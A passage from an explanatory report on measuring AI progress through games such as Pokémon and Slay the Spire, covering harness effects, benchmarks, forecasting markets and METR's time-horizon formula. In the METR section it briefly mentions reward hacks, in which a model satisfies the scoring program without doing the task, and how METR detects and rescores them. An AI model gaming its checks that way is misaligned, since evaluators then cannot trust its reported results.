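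Hu treats the threefold gap as a rough measure of the effect of losing the walkthroughs, but warns that the games differ in more than familiarity. The fan-made game begins in a warehouse maze much harder than FireRed's first town. Its release date doesn't guarantee that it was new to the model, because Anthropic's system card indicates that the company was still collecting some training data in early 2026. Hu's argument therefore depends on how little people had written about the game.

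Fable 5's trouble with the map is consistent with its result on Blueprint-Bench 2, a test in which models draw floor plans from about 20 photographs of an apartment. It scored 38.6%, which Anthropic reports was the best result of any model, but people scored 58.6%.

Anthropic's launch page also includes a result from Slay the Spire, a game in which the player climbs a tower while building a deck of cards. The map, enemies and rewards change each time, so the player can't follow a route from a walkthrough. Letting the model keep notes in files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often.

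The first figure means that the files improved Fable 5's score three times as much as Opus 4.8's, for example by six points rather than two, but Anthropic gives neither the scores nor the scale. Reaching the final act three times as often could mean 90% of games against 30%, or 3% against 1%. This is still more direct evidence about memory than the FireRed run, because Anthropic compared play with and without the files. Strategy guides for the game exist, but both models could have learned from them, and no guide can describe a map that the game has just generated.

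Better use of notes in one game doesn't guarantee better results on every long task. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, using the test's own system for managing context. Fable 5 ended its best run with $5,680, slightly less than Opus 4.8's $5,787.

Hu proposes a version of FireRed with the same graphics and rules but a rearranged map, to separate memory from ability. The most informative test would have an older Claude model and Fable 5 each play both versions several times in the same harness. If Fable 5 kept its lead on the rearranged map, better recall of the original map could not explain that lead. If the lead disappeared, recall would be the most likely explanation for Fable 5's advantage on the original.

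A drawback of a rearranged map is that a model that remembers the original well would keep walking to where places used to be, so it might do worse than a model that remembered nothing. A third version with the same graphics but new towns, names and errands would avoid this. It would also come closest to what many readers pictured when Anthropic announced that Fable 5 had finished the game from screenshots alone.

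## Tests that hold the harness fixed

Jev, a cheap model that doesn't generate text, finished Pokémon Red in September 2026 in 16,150 decisions, at a cost of $1.65. When it had to choose the buttons itself, it could not leave the first town. The rest of the system accounted for the difference, so a milestone chart that included both attempts would put the same model at the top and near the bottom. To compare models, researchers need to give them the same software, and several groups have built tests that do this.

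### What Jev did and what it left to others

TypeSafe AI launched Jev on 15 September 2026. A developer sends Jev some facts and a question, and it returns a choice from a set, a score, or the probability that the answer is yes (paddo, 2026, *The Thirty-Cent Judge*). Christian Mathiesen of the software company Frigade connected it to Pokémon Red. Ordinary software read the game's memory, found the paths and supplied the goals, while Jev picked from a list of options. According to Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, Jev beat the game in less than a week, and Claude Opus 5 coached it through dead ends.

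Mathiesen writes in *Jev Plays Pokémon Red* that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". Mathiesen had a commercial reason to stress this point, since the page also advertises Frigade's product, which guides people through apps. But Jev's failure with the buttons still supports the claim.

The software handled most of the tasks that had stopped language models for months, so Jev never had to look for a door. In *Research Notes*, Gemini and Claude still mistook open ground for buildings after the author had marked the impassable squares in red, and they could spend a long time trying to enter a building from every side.

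The low price mostly reflects the kind of model. Jev's run cost about a hundredth of a cent per decision, whereas Fable 5 cost Hu nearly four cents per turn in FireRed. But Fable 5 was reading the screen, planning the route and keeping notes. The $1.65 is also hard to compare with other runs unless it includes the cost of Opus 5's help.

### The GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 runs

OpenAI's models had some of the lowest step counts. GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps in August 2025. Later that year, GPT-5.1 finished Pokémon Crystal in 9,454 steps and 108 hours, about three times as long as a human player needs. Its harness was fairly simple for the time, though it included a map.

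| Model | Game | Steps or decisions to finish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Red | 6,470 |
| GPT-5.1 | Crystal | 9,454 |
| Jev | Red | 16,150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | 24,178 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | About 36,800 |

Ranking the models by this table would put Jev above both Gemini models. Even the two Crystal runs are hard to compare. Gemini 3 Pro took about 2.6 times as many steps as GPT-5.1 but nearly four times as many hours, partly because Google's servers were overloaded. The harnesses also differed, and either may have let its model do more in a single step.

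Running all of these models in one harness would settle much of this. As of late 2025, nobody had done so for a full game, partly because the developers behind the Claude, Gemini and GPT runs each had free access to only one company's models.

People also leave out the conditions behind figures when they repeat them. According to *SpeedrunBench* (2026), a paper that tests how fast agents can finish video games, Gemini 2.5 Pro cleared Pokémon in 406.5 hours "over two attempts". That was the time for the second run alone, and the first took twice as long.

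### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten and colleagues designed the PokéAgent Challenge because the well-known runs were hard to compare. Those runs used different games, harnesses and criteria, so, they argue, nobody could tell whether a success came from the model, the harness, or assumptions in the software that made the screen easier to interpret. They ask, for example, whether Gemini 3 Pro finishing a game was a better result than Claude Opus 4.6 reaching Victory Road.

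The challenge began as a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and continues as a public benchmark. One track consists of two-player battles. The other covers the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first gym leader, Roxanne. Agents in the Emerald track see the screen and receive a few facts about their team, such as species, levels and health. They don't receive puzzle states, the positions of moving obstacles, or lists of items and moves.

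An agent's main score is the percentage of the fifteen milestones it reaches. The organisers rank agents that reach all fifteen by how long they took, and break ties by the number of actions. The game keeps running while the model thinks, so a slow model loses time with every pause. Ranking by time also keeps the test useful once many agents can reach every milestone, because the percentage would no longer separate them.

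#### Separating the harness from the model

Karten and colleagues describe each system by five features: its tools, its memory, the information it gets about the game, the feedback it gets on its play, and any extra training of the model. They run different models in one harness and compare that harness with general-purpose coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI.

The shared harness gives the model a lot of help, including a path-finding tool and a store of past discoveries. One copy of the model plans the route and hands battles and gym puzzles to other copies with their own instructions. Another copy checks whether the agent has completed its current objective. When the agent gets stuck, another compares its situation with reference data that includes the game's actual maps. The organisers left out web search and fan-written guides because guides sometimes made play worse. The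 agent found contradictory advice or followed instructions for a different version of the game, as Gemini had when it searched Pokémon Blue for the Tea.

| Player | Time to beat Roxanne |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Heatz, the winning team | 40 minutes |
| Average human | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| anthonys, the fastest entry that relied on a language model during play | 1 hour 29 minutes |
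| Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness, average | About 2 hours 24 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organisers' harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the same harness, and even Sonnet's fastest run took more than two and a half times as long as Flash's average. The difference must come from the models, including how quickly they respond. The public streams of Claude and Gemini could not support such a conclusion.

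Sonnet's slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest, with the same model and harness. This directly measures how much luck can matter on a route that an average person finishes in under an hour and a half. The public runs were far longer, which left more room for luck, so a twofold or threefold difference between two single runs is weak evidence about the models.

The scoring also affects the ranking. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest of the five models but used more actions than the larger Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer would prefer Flash for speed and Pro for fewer decisions.

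#### Is a harness necessary?

Six of the 22 teams with valid entries in the Emerald track reached every milestone. The top two trained specialised neural networks to play, and the winner was more than twice as fast as the best entry that used a language model throughout. General-purpose models therefore still lagged well behind systems built for the game.

The fastest language-model entry also finished about 55 minutes sooner than the organisers' best average. Better software probably explains some of the difference, though the team may have used a different model.

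Karten and colleagues report that frontier models with no harness completed effectively 0% of the task. The models wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. The coding agents also did poorly, even though they used models that could succeed in the organisers' harness. They lost track of their progress and made false assumptions about what they had already done. The organisers conclude that models need a harness to make any progress.

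*Continual Harness*, published two months later by a team that again included Karten, qualifies that conclusion. In that paper, Gemini 3 Pro reached almost every milestone up to Emerald's third gym with a very simple harness. The two results are compatible if a little help accounts for most of the improvement, or if the models that failed were weaker. Either way, researchers need to specify whether a test uses no harness or a simple one, because the two conditions are very different.

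The organisers write that their results reflect the model and harness together, and that differences between models can't be attributed to "raw" ability alone. A model might do badly because it works poorly with this particular harness. Testing the same models in several harnesses would show whether their ranking stays the same.

#### Battles and other benchmarks

The battle track offers some evidence that skill at Pokémon only partly goes with skill at other things. A separate analysis of 83 models on 49 ordinary benchmarks had found that two underlying factors explained more than 90% of the differences in scores, so a model that does well on one such test usually does well on the others. Karten and colleagues found that the same two factors explained only 27% of the differences in battle ratings among 16 of these models. The rank correlation between battle ratings and individual benchmarks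 averaged 0.45, and the highest was 0.77.

They take this as a sign that Pokémon battles measure abilities that ordinary tests miss. It could equally mean that progress at Pokémon is a weaker sign of progress elsewhere than many observers assume. But sixteen models is a small sample, and a battle is a short contest against an opponent. The result doesn't apply directly to the story, where the main difficulty is finding the way and remembering what to do.

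### VideoGameBench and the models of 2025

Unlike the PokéAgent harness, *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) gives models almost no help. It tests whether they can complete ten popular games from the 1990s. The model receives raw images and a general description of the goals and controls, with no software tailored to a particular game. In the main version, the game runs in real time. A second version, VideoGameBench Lite, pauses the game while the model decides what to do.

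The best scores in May 2025 were 0.48% on the main version and 1.6% on Lite, and the leading models were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most attempts barely got past the start of a game. Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues consider slow responses a major limitation, but the low score on Lite means there must have been others.

In the same month, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue on a stream using Joel Zhang's harness, though anyone judging by the benchmark alone would have thought it could hardly begin a long video game. Both results were accurate for the help the model had in each case.

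The 2025 scores are now out of date. Fable 5 has since finished FireRed from screenshots, though it could keep notes and knew the story in advance. VideoGameBench still has an advantage over any single-game test, because developers can't tune the harness to one game's obstacles and a model needs more than one memorised walkthrough. *SpeedrunBench* points out that the PokéAgent Challenge, by contrast, covers only Pokémon.

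### When a fixed harness isn't neutral

Using the same software for every model can put one of them at a disadvantage. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must work out. According to R&D World, every frontier model scored below 1% when the test launched. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls and compresses long conversations, so that the model can reuse earlier work.

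A harness that discards this reasoning treats every model alike, but it does the most harm to models that rely on that reasoning. If each company supplies its own adapter, each model can perform at its best, but the scores again partly reflect the company's software. Either rule is reasonable, and publishing scores under both would show readers how much the choice affects the results.

The distinction becomes harder to draw when the model writes the harness. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, on its third attempt. Astra built its own harness, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. In January, Kenny had believed that the way to win was to build a perfect harness by hand.

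Jev and Astra both depended on software that handled tedious parts of the game. Jev's software was evidence of what the model lacked, whereas Astra's ability to write its own was part of what the model could do. A test that forbids models to write their own tools won't measure this ability, but one that allows it will measure programming as well as play.

### SpireClimb

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built SpireClimb around Slay the Spire, the card game in which Fable 5 had reached the final act more often than Opus 4.8. Models play by clicking on the screen. Epoch runs many games at several difficulty levels and reports the share the models win.

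Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that frontier models could barely beat the game a few months earlier but now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting. At the hardest, the best wins 20%. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give more of the results:

| Player | Easiest setting | Hardest setting | Hardest setting of the sequel |
|---|---|---|---|
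| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 17% | 35% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | | 20% | |
| Top human players, estimated | | 85% | 95% |

The other models won almost none of their games at the hardest setting.

Epoch included the 2026 sequel to check how much the models' performance depended on what they had read about the original. Astra won a larger share of games in the sequel, but its hardest setting is easier, as the human estimates also suggest. Mantell and Stewart reasonably conclude only that the scores on the original didn't come solely from prior knowledge. The results can't show how much that knowledge helped, because the two games differ in difficulty as well as familiarity.

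The hardest setting also leaves plenty of room for improvement. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, reports that a program of the same name, trained only to play Slay the Spire, won 90 of 100 games at a comparable level with one of the game's characters. The program learned from about 13.8 million games and received the state of the game directly instead of reading a screen. Its record shows that general models' low win rates aren't due to unwinnable games.

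### What repeated games and harder settings add

A win rate measures how reliably a model succeeds, while a single completed story shows only that it can. Suppose one model would finish a Pokémon game 90% of the time and another 40% of the time. If each plays once, there is a 42% chance that both finish or both fail, which would make them look equal, and a 4% chance that only the weaker one finishes.

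After 100 games each, the gap between 90% and 40% would be unmistakable. But if Epoch had run GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra 100 times each at the hardest setting, the difference between 20% and 17% could easily be due to chance. Reliably separating two models that close would take more than a thousand games each. Astra's results at the two settings differ by much more, so far fewer games would be enough to confirm that difference.

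Adjustable difficulty delays saturation. At the easiest setting, the leading models win nearly every game, so further improvement would barely change their scores. The hardest setting still separates Astra and Sol from models that win almost no games. Pokémon Red has one story at one level of difficulty, so testers can't make it harder once a model has finished it.

Testing at several difficulty settings also shows where performance drops. Two models could both win 95% of easy games while one wins half of the harder games and the other wins none. METR's task suite provides similar information by using tasks of different lengths. Pokémon's obstacles also vary in difficulty, but a model meets them in a mostly fixed order, so if it gets stuck at Erika's gym, the run can't show how it would have handled Victory Road.

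Losing also matters more in Slay the Spire. A defeated Pokémon team recovers, and the player can try again for as long as the budget lasts. Opus 4.5 could therefore wander through Silph Co. until it found the key. In Slay the Spire, defeat ends the game, and the next game is different, so persistence can't make up for poor decisions in the same way.

### What shorter tests leave out

Short tests are practical to repeat, but they lack the continuity that made Pokémon interesting to Hershey. A game of Slay the Spire takes Amber Eye 30 to 60 minutes. General models may take much longer, and Mantell and Stewart describe SpireClimb as a test of playing for long stretches without help. But each game starts afresh, so a false belief about one game's map doesn't mislead the model for weeks afterward.

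Some of the most revealing moments in the Pokémon runs, such as Opus 4.5's return to the Safari Zone for the Gold Teeth, depended on events many thousands of steps apart. A model that plays well for an hour may still handle such situations badly, and a high win rate in short games wouldn't show this weakness.

The PokéAgent Challenge keeps a little of this, since agents must return to earlier areas on the route to Roxanne. But it stops before the long dungeons and easily forgotten errands of the later game. Karten and colleagues chose the first gym to keep costs reasonable, and they expect to extend the milestones as agents improve. A full game would test memory better, but at several thousand dollars a run, few groups could afford enough repetitions to measure how much luck affects the results.

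In another Epoch AI test, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models play short sessions of an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness and try to improve by keeping notes from one session to the next. The game consists almost entirely of cards and needs very little spatial reasoning, so a model that uses its notes well is less likely to score badly because of poor vision. An agent that records a wrong conclusion can also carry it into later attempts, much as Claude did in the Cinnabar Mansion, and the researchers can see whether its scores suffer.

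## How forecasters, commentators and the press read the milestones

Within weeks of Anthropic's first chart, people were betting on when Claude would finish the game. Forum writers argued about what its failures meant, and gaming journalists compared the models with children. Many of the bets have since been resolved, and the results show how well people predicted progress from the runs they were watching.

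### Forecasts of a win

Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, opened the question *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) on 11 March 2025. An early median was 13 July 2025, with half of the probability between 12 June and 4 September. Forecasters gave a 4.9% chance that Claude would still be playing after the end of the year. They later moved their estimate past 31 December. Claude won in May 2026, ten months after the early median. The question had only five forecasters at first and eight later, so it is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

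One follower of the stream, who had been giving forecasters regular updates, took part of the blame for the optimism of 2025 and thought the community did much better in 2026, when from February onwards it mostly expected a win in May or June. If so, the forecast was very accurate, but it was also easier to make, because by February Claude had won all eight badges and had only the Victory Road cave and the final battles left. Forecasters mainly had to guess when Anthropic would release a model that could get through Victory Road.

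Manifold, a site where people bet play money, offered bets on many smaller events. *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and drew 111 traders. At one point, traders gave Claude a 73% chance of winning a fourth badge and a 71% chance of entering Erika's gym. Those chances later fell to 37% and 24%, and Claude had done neither when the run ended in August. Traders also put an 18% chance on Hershey making changes to help Claude see cuttable trees, so some of them had evidently noticed that Claude had trouble seeing them.

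The market also recorded progress that the badge count did not show. Opus 4 entered Rock Tunnel, which no earlier Claude run had reached, and went on to Lavender Town and Celadon City. It had three badges by step 50,000, compared with about step 61,000 in an earlier run that traders used for comparison. Opus 4 therefore got further through the story than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had by then, although it won no more badges.

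### Deciding what counts as a win

The Manifold market *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?* (2025) banned special training on video games and hints aimed at a particular obstacle, but allowed general changes to the harness during a run. Its creator considered Claude's path-finding tool "a little bit cheating" and wrote that a win with help roughly twice as bad might not count.

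The market's creator ruled that Gemini 2.5 Pro's first win on Pokémon Blue, in May 2025, didn't count, because Zhang had added the boulder-puzzle helper partway through. On 4 June, with Gemini's second run well under way, the creator decided that this run would count if Zhang gave no further help, because the helper had been there from the start. The creator called the set-up "on the edge", and the market paid out on 10 June.

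This rule prevents a developer from rescuing a stuck model, but it doesn't limit the total amount of help. Because the ruling came late, traders who put the chance of a win at 85% on Manifold were estimating both whether a model would finish and whether the creator would accept its harness.

Traders were less confident that a rival would overtake Claude. In the Manifold market *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?*, the probability was 44% when there were five traders and 41% when there were ten. OpenAI's o3 finished Red in June 2025, almost a year before Claude.

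In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, gave about an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. Cotra specified that the model could have no special training and that its harness could give it no more help than the one on the Claude stream.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
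|---|---|---|
| When will Claude finish its first Pokémon game? | 13 July 2025 (early median) | May 2026 |
| Will Opus 4 win a fourth badge? | 73%, later 37% | No |
| Will any language model finish a Pokémon game in 2025, within the rules on help? | 85% | Yes, in June 2025 |
| Will another language model finish Red before Claude? | 44%, later 41% | Yes, in June 2025 |
| Will an AI match a typical ten-year-old by the end of 2026? | About 80% | Yes, in Cotra's judgment |

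Forecasters expected too much of Claude on Hershey's stream and, at least in one small market, too little of its rivals. Differences between the harnesses could plausibly explain this. Hershey did little to get Claude past the obstacles that stopped it for months, while o3, according to a comment on Manifold, used the Gemini harness. Predicting the date of a win also meant predicting how much help developers would build into the harness.

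### Was Fable 5 as good as a ten-year-old?

In August 2026, Planned Obsolescence counted the forecast as met. Cotra cited Opus 4.7's win on Red and Fable 5's win on FireRed, which took about 50 hours of play, according to the post. Cotra thought a child might need roughly as long. Anthropic's launch page gave no playing time. It matters whether the 50 hours are real time or time on the game's clock, which seemed unreliable in Hu's run.

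Cotra also argued that Fable 5 was much more efficient than a child, because a child's brain does far more computation. The post estimates about 10¹⁵ operations a second for the child and 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token for a leading model. Over 50 hours, the child's brain would perform 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, enough for the model to process 450 million tokens. By these estimates, Fable 5 was more efficient only if it processed fewer than 450 million tokens, and Anthropic hasn't published its token count. Gemini 3 Pro used 1.88 billion tokens to play Crystal, a longer game.

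Cotra picked tasks in five areas, including mathematics and party planning, and concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. But Cotra didn't automatically raise the odds of more extreme events, such as the automation of AI research. One reason was that the tasks had to be easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Pokémon is a good example because it has a clear ending.

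### Stalls and breakthroughs

In March 2025, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was lost in Mt. Moon, *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* argued that executive function, meaning the ability to set goals, rank them and direct attention, was still an unsolved problem. The post acknowledged that each Claude model had played better than the last, but described executive function as the main ability still missing, despite all the extra computation and software that developers had added.

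Engadget called the stream an unconvincing glimpse of AI's future, but also reported Hershey's view that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would give up a wrong assumption after some hours, while earlier models would keep it indefinitely. Hershey was unsure how useful the game would be as a benchmark inside Anthropic.

When Opus 4.5 got past Erika's gym and the Team Rocket Hideout, followers of the stream took this as some confirmation of claims that it was a substantial advance, though they saw no sign of human-level AI. One programmer replied that Opus 4.5 could already write a thousand lines of good code in a day with some human feedback, and suspected that poor vision explained much of its trouble in the game. On that view, getting stuck in Pokémon is weak evidence of how well a model does work that is entirely in text.

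Expectations of what a win would mean also fell. In February 2025, The Information asked whether finishing the game would be a sign of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people in every area). Dianne Penn of Anthropic laughed and replied, "We'd be a lot closer". Hershey said it would "make me question some things". When Claude won, its closest observers described a series of small gains.

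Many followers considered the Claude stream the best test of underlying progress, because other harnesses gave more help. One forum commenter objected that withholding a good harness might be like testing a model with parts of its brain switched off. The Claude stream had also become less distinctive by the time Opus 4.7 won, because Gemini had finished Blue again about two months earlier in a harness that Claude's followers considered comparable. That harness had no built-up map, ready-made path-finder or helper for boulder puzzles, though Gemini could write its own path-finding programs.

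Others rejected any strict comparison. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* stated that "this is not a rigorous benchmark", since the two models played under different conditions. People still learned from the runs, and some of the most detailed accounts of Claude's improvement came from followers who also warned that the game was too long and expensive for a proper test.

### Why people trusted what they saw

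An editor at LessWrong, the forum that published many of these accounts, explained the appeal of Pokémon as a measure when selecting a post about Opus 4.5 for wider attention. To understand a benchmark score, readers must know how hard the questions are. Few people study the questions closely, and those who do usually already know how well the models performed, so they may judge a question easy simply because a model answered it. The editor had learned as a child how hard Pokémon was, long before any language model played it, and could therefore judge the models against an independent standard. The editor accepted that this approach lacked the statistical strength of a proper test.

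The argument works best for long puzzles and complicated errands. Claude spent at least a day in Mt. Moon, where The Information's reporter remembered getting lost at age eight. Childhood experience is a poorer guide to how hard it is for a model to recognise a door or a tree.

Viewers could also see why a run was failing, whereas a score would have shown only the delay. In May 2025, Claude needed a Pokémon that could learn Cut. One Manifold trader noticed that while Claude was battling a wild Oddish, the harness's critic wrongly advised that Oddish couldn't learn the move.

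But watching closely didn't always produce good predictions. During Opus 4.5's run, viewers repeatedly declared the model doomed and asked Hershey to intervene before it stumbled on the solution. A year earlier, the forecasts had been too optimistic.

Charts condensed months of play into a form people could share. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that focuses heavily on AI risk, shared one, and followers of the stream reproduced it in their account of Opus 4.6. A chart of step counts would show how quickly that model reached Victory Road, but viewers of the stream that spring would mostly have seen it pushing boulders around a cave.

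### Hours in place of compute

Gaming journalists mostly judged the models by how long they took. PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokemon* compared the 406.5 hours of Gemini's second run with the 26 hours a person needs. GamesRadar's *Google AI is worse at Pokemon than I was* suggested that pressing buttons at random might have beaten the first run's 813 hours. The nearest real comparison to random play is Twitch Plays Pokémon, in which thousands of viewers typed commands at once in 2014. According to the entertainment site Popverse, that crowd took just under 400 hours, about the same as Gemini's second run. But the crowd could read the screen and agree on a plan, so its play was chaotic but far from random.

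Hours are a fair answer to whether Gemini played as quickly as a person, but not to how much computation it used.

Both outlets attributed the faster second run to Zhang's tweaks, although that run also used a newer model. The Decoder article *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* was more careful and mentioned "significant technical support" in its opening summary.

Popverse ranked o3 well behind other models because it had only three badges after almost 150 hours. Popverse wrote that OpenAI had tested the model, whereas the Manifold comment about the borrowed Gemini harness credited only "someone". Early in 2026, 3DTested's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are competing to see whose AI can play* similarly described a contest between the companies, based on a Wall Street Journal report, although Zhang had started the Gemini stream independently.

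Reporters and readers had even less information about Fable 5's FireRed run. For context, Hu cited VideoGameBench, where the leading models of 2025 had scored between 0% and 0.9% on Pokémon Crystal, playing in real time from raw screenshots.

### After the Champion

Public interest in the Claude runs had begun to fade before Claude won. The Opus 4 market had 111 traders, while Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists 91 for the Opus 4.5 market and 73 for Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.7 market had 37 but was still open. The Claude and Gemini streams have attracted little notice since June 2026.

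Followers of the stream wanted a less famous game that depended less on vision, and pointed to experiments with Civilization V and Slay the Spire. Cotra had already chosen Slay the Spire 2 as the harder test, partly because models had less about it to memorise. In January, Cotra thought an AI would probably not match a top player by the end of 2026. In August, the post cited a project whose agents won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty and none of the 21 they played two levels higher. GPT-6 Astra has since done much better in Epoch AI's tests, though it still wins far fewer games than top players.

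NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* describes a more demanding standard, under which an AI must learn an unfamiliar game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without earlier exposure or vast amounts of simulated practice. It calls this far beyond current systems. That judgment is out of date for small games, since Astra has mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Long games may still be harder, as Fable 5's slow start in the fan-made Pokémon game suggests.

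In September 2026, Astra also finished Portal, a 3D puzzle game in which the player makes linked openings in walls and floors. An enthusiast called CozyBlaze ran the experiment. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the run took 24 hours and 3,336 tool calls, and would have cost $571.18 at OpenAI's standard prices, though a $200 subscription covered it. On average, each call took about 26 seconds and would have cost about 17 cents at standard prices.

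Portal stayed paused while Astra thought, and Astra received the character's position as well as screenshots. The video lasts about two hours with the pauses cut, so Astra spent most of the 24-hour run thinking. CozyBlaze warned against treating the run as a benchmark. Portal has been on sale since 2007, and Astra could have learned solutions to its puzzles from published walkthroughs.

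## METR's task time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the progress of AI models by the time a skilled person needs to do the same task. This measure is more general than a badge count, which means little outside its game. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR's chart of horizons against release dates shows exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write that the chart helped to start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development.

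### Timing people and running models

METR first collects tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours.

METR then hires professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. About four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow time than an ordinary average does. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR has too few valid times and uses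 an expert's figure instead.

METR runs each model six times on every task, with a limit on tokens and time. Software and human reviewers look for reward hacks, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, and METR rescores the runs that contain them.

METR tries each model on a small practice set and picks a harness that suits it, whereas the PokéAgent Challenge holds the harness fixed. Part of a model's horizon may therefore reflect the choice of harness. When METR moved to new testing software in January 2026, it ran five models on the same tasks under both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes with the old software to 164 with the new, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. The error ranges overlap widely, but o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better with the old software.

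### The formula

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the chance of success for a task of any length. If *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* is the slope, the chance of success *p* is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*β* × log₂(*t*/*h*)))

The base-2 logarithm is the number of times *h* must double to reach *t*. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and *p* is one half. The slope determines how fast success falls with each doubling.

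Suppose a hypothetical model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the exponent is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%.

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
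| 8 hours | 14% |

The 80% horizon is the task length *t* at which *p* is 0.8. The odds of success are then four to one, so *β* × log₂(*t*/*h*) equals −ln 4, or −1.39. With *β* at 0.6, *t* is 2.3 doublings below the 50% horizon of one hour, which makes the 80% horizon about 12 minutes. If *β* were 1.2, the 50% horizon would still be an hour, but the 80% horizon would be 27 minutes.

The 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement, because the 50% horizon and the slope determine the whole curve. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, explained in a note for METR (2026) that a model's 80% horizon can fall even as it gets better at long tasks. Suppose the invented model wins more of the long tasks, which raises its 50% horizon to 80 minutes and flattens its slope to 0.4. Its 80% horizon drops to about 7 minutes, even if it does as well as before on short tasks.

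### What a horizon leaves open

A horizon measures only how long a task takes a person, though people often take it for the length of time a model can run unaided. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. They can also run for far longer than their horizon. 9to5Mac reported that Claude Opus 4 could play Pokémon for 24 hours, while its horizon was 101 minutes.

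A model can also reach a 50% success rate in different ways. It might have an even chance of passing each task of a given length, or it might always pass half of them and always fail the rest. Both models would have the same horizon, but the first would pass a random task twice in a row 25% of the time, and the second 50% of the time. Real models fall in between. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

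Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent and the curve were right. Repeated runs therefore carry information that the curve discards, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that researchers need them to learn how an agent's risk of failure builds up during a task. Someone deciding whether to delegate a job also needs to know how likely a retry is to help.

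Horizons at 99% reliability would be more useful for many jobs. Kwa estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths. Nearly all the tasks would also have to be free of errors, because a model can't pass 99% of them if 2% are broken.

### From seven months to four

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 with 170 tasks. It found that the longest horizon among available models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and extrapolated that models would reach a horizon of one month of work (167 hours) in 2030.

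In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, leaving 228. The number that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The new suite gave a faster recent trend:

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days, using old estimates for the earliest models |
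| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The faster pace since 2023 comes partly from a change in METR's tasks and partly from the models. On the new tasks, the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, though the models themselves hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. But the doubling time is shorter in the later years on both the old and new suites, so the choice of tasks can't account for all of the acceleration.

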